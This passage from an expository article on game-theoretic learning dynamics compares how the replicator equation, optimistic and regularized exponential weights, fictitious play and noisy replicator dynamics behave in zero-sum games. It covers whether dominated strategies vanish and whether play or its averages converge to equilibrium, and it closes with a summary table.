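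Convergence can take extremely long for the same reason. If the smallest equilibrium probability is δ, Lazarsfeld and colleagues find that convergence time in their worst cases grows at least as fast as e^(1/δ). Lowering δ from 10% to 5% multiplies this factor by about 22,000. They also prove that for any number of rounds there is a two-by-two game in which play starts from even mixing and stays far from the equilibrium throughout. But in two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the players have little to gain by switching at some point during play. The smallest such gain over T rounds shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√T. Play can therefore be far from the equilibrium probabilities and still be hard to exploit.

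According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), no bound on the speed of convergence under this rule holds for all games. The paper proposes that both players instead play the running averages of an underlying algorithm's strategies. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, each player can work out the payoffs the algorithm needs from the change in observed payoffs. Play then converges whenever the algorithm's averages do.

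Whether optimism helps depends on the game. Cheung and Piliouras show that in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the optimistic rule expands volume and the ordinary one contracts it, the reverse of what happens in zero-sum games. Its benefits do extend beyond zero-sum games, however. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) establishes convergence rates for harmonic games, a broader class in which players' interests conflict.

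### A bonus for rare strategies

Another way to make play converge is to change the payoffs. Suppose players still follow the replicator equation, but strategy i earns (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln xᵢ, where τ is a small positive number. Rarer strategies then receive a larger bonus. If D now measures divergence from the modified game's equilibrium, the zero-sum payoffs cancel as before and only the bonus affects D. The bonus makes D fall at a rate of at least τD, so play converges exponentially to that equilibrium. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) applies this idea to games in which players do not see everything that has happened.

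The bonus also prevents the elimination of dominated strategies. If a strategy always earns 1 less than another and τ is 0.2, its share settles at about 0.7% of the other's. Reaching an equilibrium of the original game requires lowering τ over time or repeatedly adjusting the bonus to favor the latest resting point.

### Fictitious play

Under fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices, so the frequency of any strictly dominated strategy tends to zero. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the frequencies approach the set of equilibria, so they converge to the equilibrium if there is only one.

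If there are several, the frequencies may never settle. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves this under four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated strategy.
- The first player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive volume.
- All of these equilibrium strategies are fully mixed.
- The first player's initial frequencies lie outside this set, as they do if she has no history.

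Her frequencies then cannot converge to any single point, however the players break ties. In one of Moon's examples, the row player's payoffs are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

The column player's only equilibrium strategy is c, while the row player may play row 1 with any probability from ¼ to ¾. While her frequency of row 1 is strictly between these limits, the column player chooses c, which gives both rows the same payoff. The row with the higher total payoff so far therefore stays ahead, and she keeps playing it until her frequency leaves the range. The column player then switches to a or b, which eventually gives the other row the higher total. Moving her frequency from ¼ to ¾ takes twice as many rounds as all earlier play, so each swing lasts about three times as long as the one before.

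At the edge of the range, Moon needs a different argument. The column player's departures from c cannot benefit all rows equally, because a mixture that did so would be a second equilibrium strategy. The worse row therefore falls further behind with each departure, on average. The frequencies could stay near one point only if that row repeatedly caught up, which would eventually take more departures than there are rounds available.

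The theorem can also apply to games with dominated strategies. After some finite time, neither player chooses a strategy that iterated elimination removes, so fictitious play continues as it would in the smaller game, with the earlier choices as its history. The theorem then applies if the smaller game meets the conditions and, at that time, the row player's frequencies among the remaining strategies are outside her equilibrium set.

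The theorem applies to fewer games than its title suggests. A zero-sum game with randomly drawn payoffs almost always has a unique equilibrium, so the theorem's conditions are met mainly when payoffs have a special structure, such as being whole numbers. Moon has also not determined exactly which games prevent convergence. In simulations of a game whose equilibria form a line segment, some runs seemed to settle and others kept drifting.

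Play does settle under the replicator equation in the example above. Only columns a and b can change the ratio of the two rows. No equilibrium uses these columns, so their shares have a finite total over time and the ratio converges. Fictitious play behaves differently because it switches completely to the leading row, however small the lead.

### Noise

The 2023 model by Engel and Piliouras adds independent random fluctuations to the payoffs in the two-player replicator equation. Because the logarithm is concave, random movements up and down raise D on average. In matching pennies, if each payoff fluctuates with variance σ² per unit of time, D rises at an average rate between σ²/2 and σ² in every interior state. Without noise D would be constant, so nothing offsets this rise.

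Engel and Piliouras analyze long-run play using invariant measures, probability distributions over states that the random process leaves unchanged. They prove that every invariant measure puts all its weight on the corners, where both players use pure strategies. The share of time the players spend noticeably mixing therefore tends to zero, even if the game's only equilibrium is fully mixed.

Play can still leave a corner. At each corner of matching pennies, the losing player could gain 2 by switching, while the noise gives her current choice an advantage of about σ². If σ² is below 2, she eventually switches, and play moves to the next corner. If we ignore fluctuations, each stay is then (2 + σ²)/(2 − σ²) times as long as the previous one, or 1.5 times when σ² is 0.4, so the averages keep swinging too. If σ² is above 2, play can remain near one corner forever.

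If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the amount of noise also determines whether dominated strategies die out. With little noise, play approaches only corners that use strategies from the maximal-support equilibrium, but with enough noise, every corner can attract play. Engel and Piliouras add to matching pennies a third row that always earns −2. An even mixture of the other two rows earns 2 more, so by the log-ratio argument, adjusted for noise, the third row dies out if σ² is below 2. If σ² is above 3, play can settle at a corner where the row player uses the third row.

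These results depend on how randomness enters the model. Engel and Piliouras note that in Fudenberg and Harris's model, where shocks affect growth, an extra term pushes play back towards the interior. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that a random version of exponential weights in discrete time also drives play to the boundary.

### The rules compared

The table applies to two-player zero-sum games in which each player has at least two surviving strategies and the game restricted to those strategies has a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. Play starts in the interior but not at an equilibrium.

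| Rule | Does a strictly dominated pure strategy vanish? | What do the surviving strategies do? | Do averages converge to equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | Yes | Keep circulating | Yes |
| Other regularized learning in continuous time | Yes | Keep circulating | Yes |
| Exponential weights, small fixed step | Yes | Spiral towards the boundary | At least approximately, with an error that shrinks with the step size |
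| Optimistic exponential weights, small fixed step | Yes | Converge, sometimes very slowly | Yes |
| Replicator equation with a bonus for rare strategies | No, it keeps a small share | Converge to the modified game's equilibrium | Only to the modified game's equilibrium |
| Fictitious play | Yes, its frequency tends to zero | Players keep switching between pure strategies | Yes, but not always to a single point if there are several equilibria |
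| Replicator equation with weak payoff noise | Yes | Move from corner to corner, with ever longer stays | Not in general |
| Replicator equation with strong payoff noise | Not always | Can remain near one corner | No |
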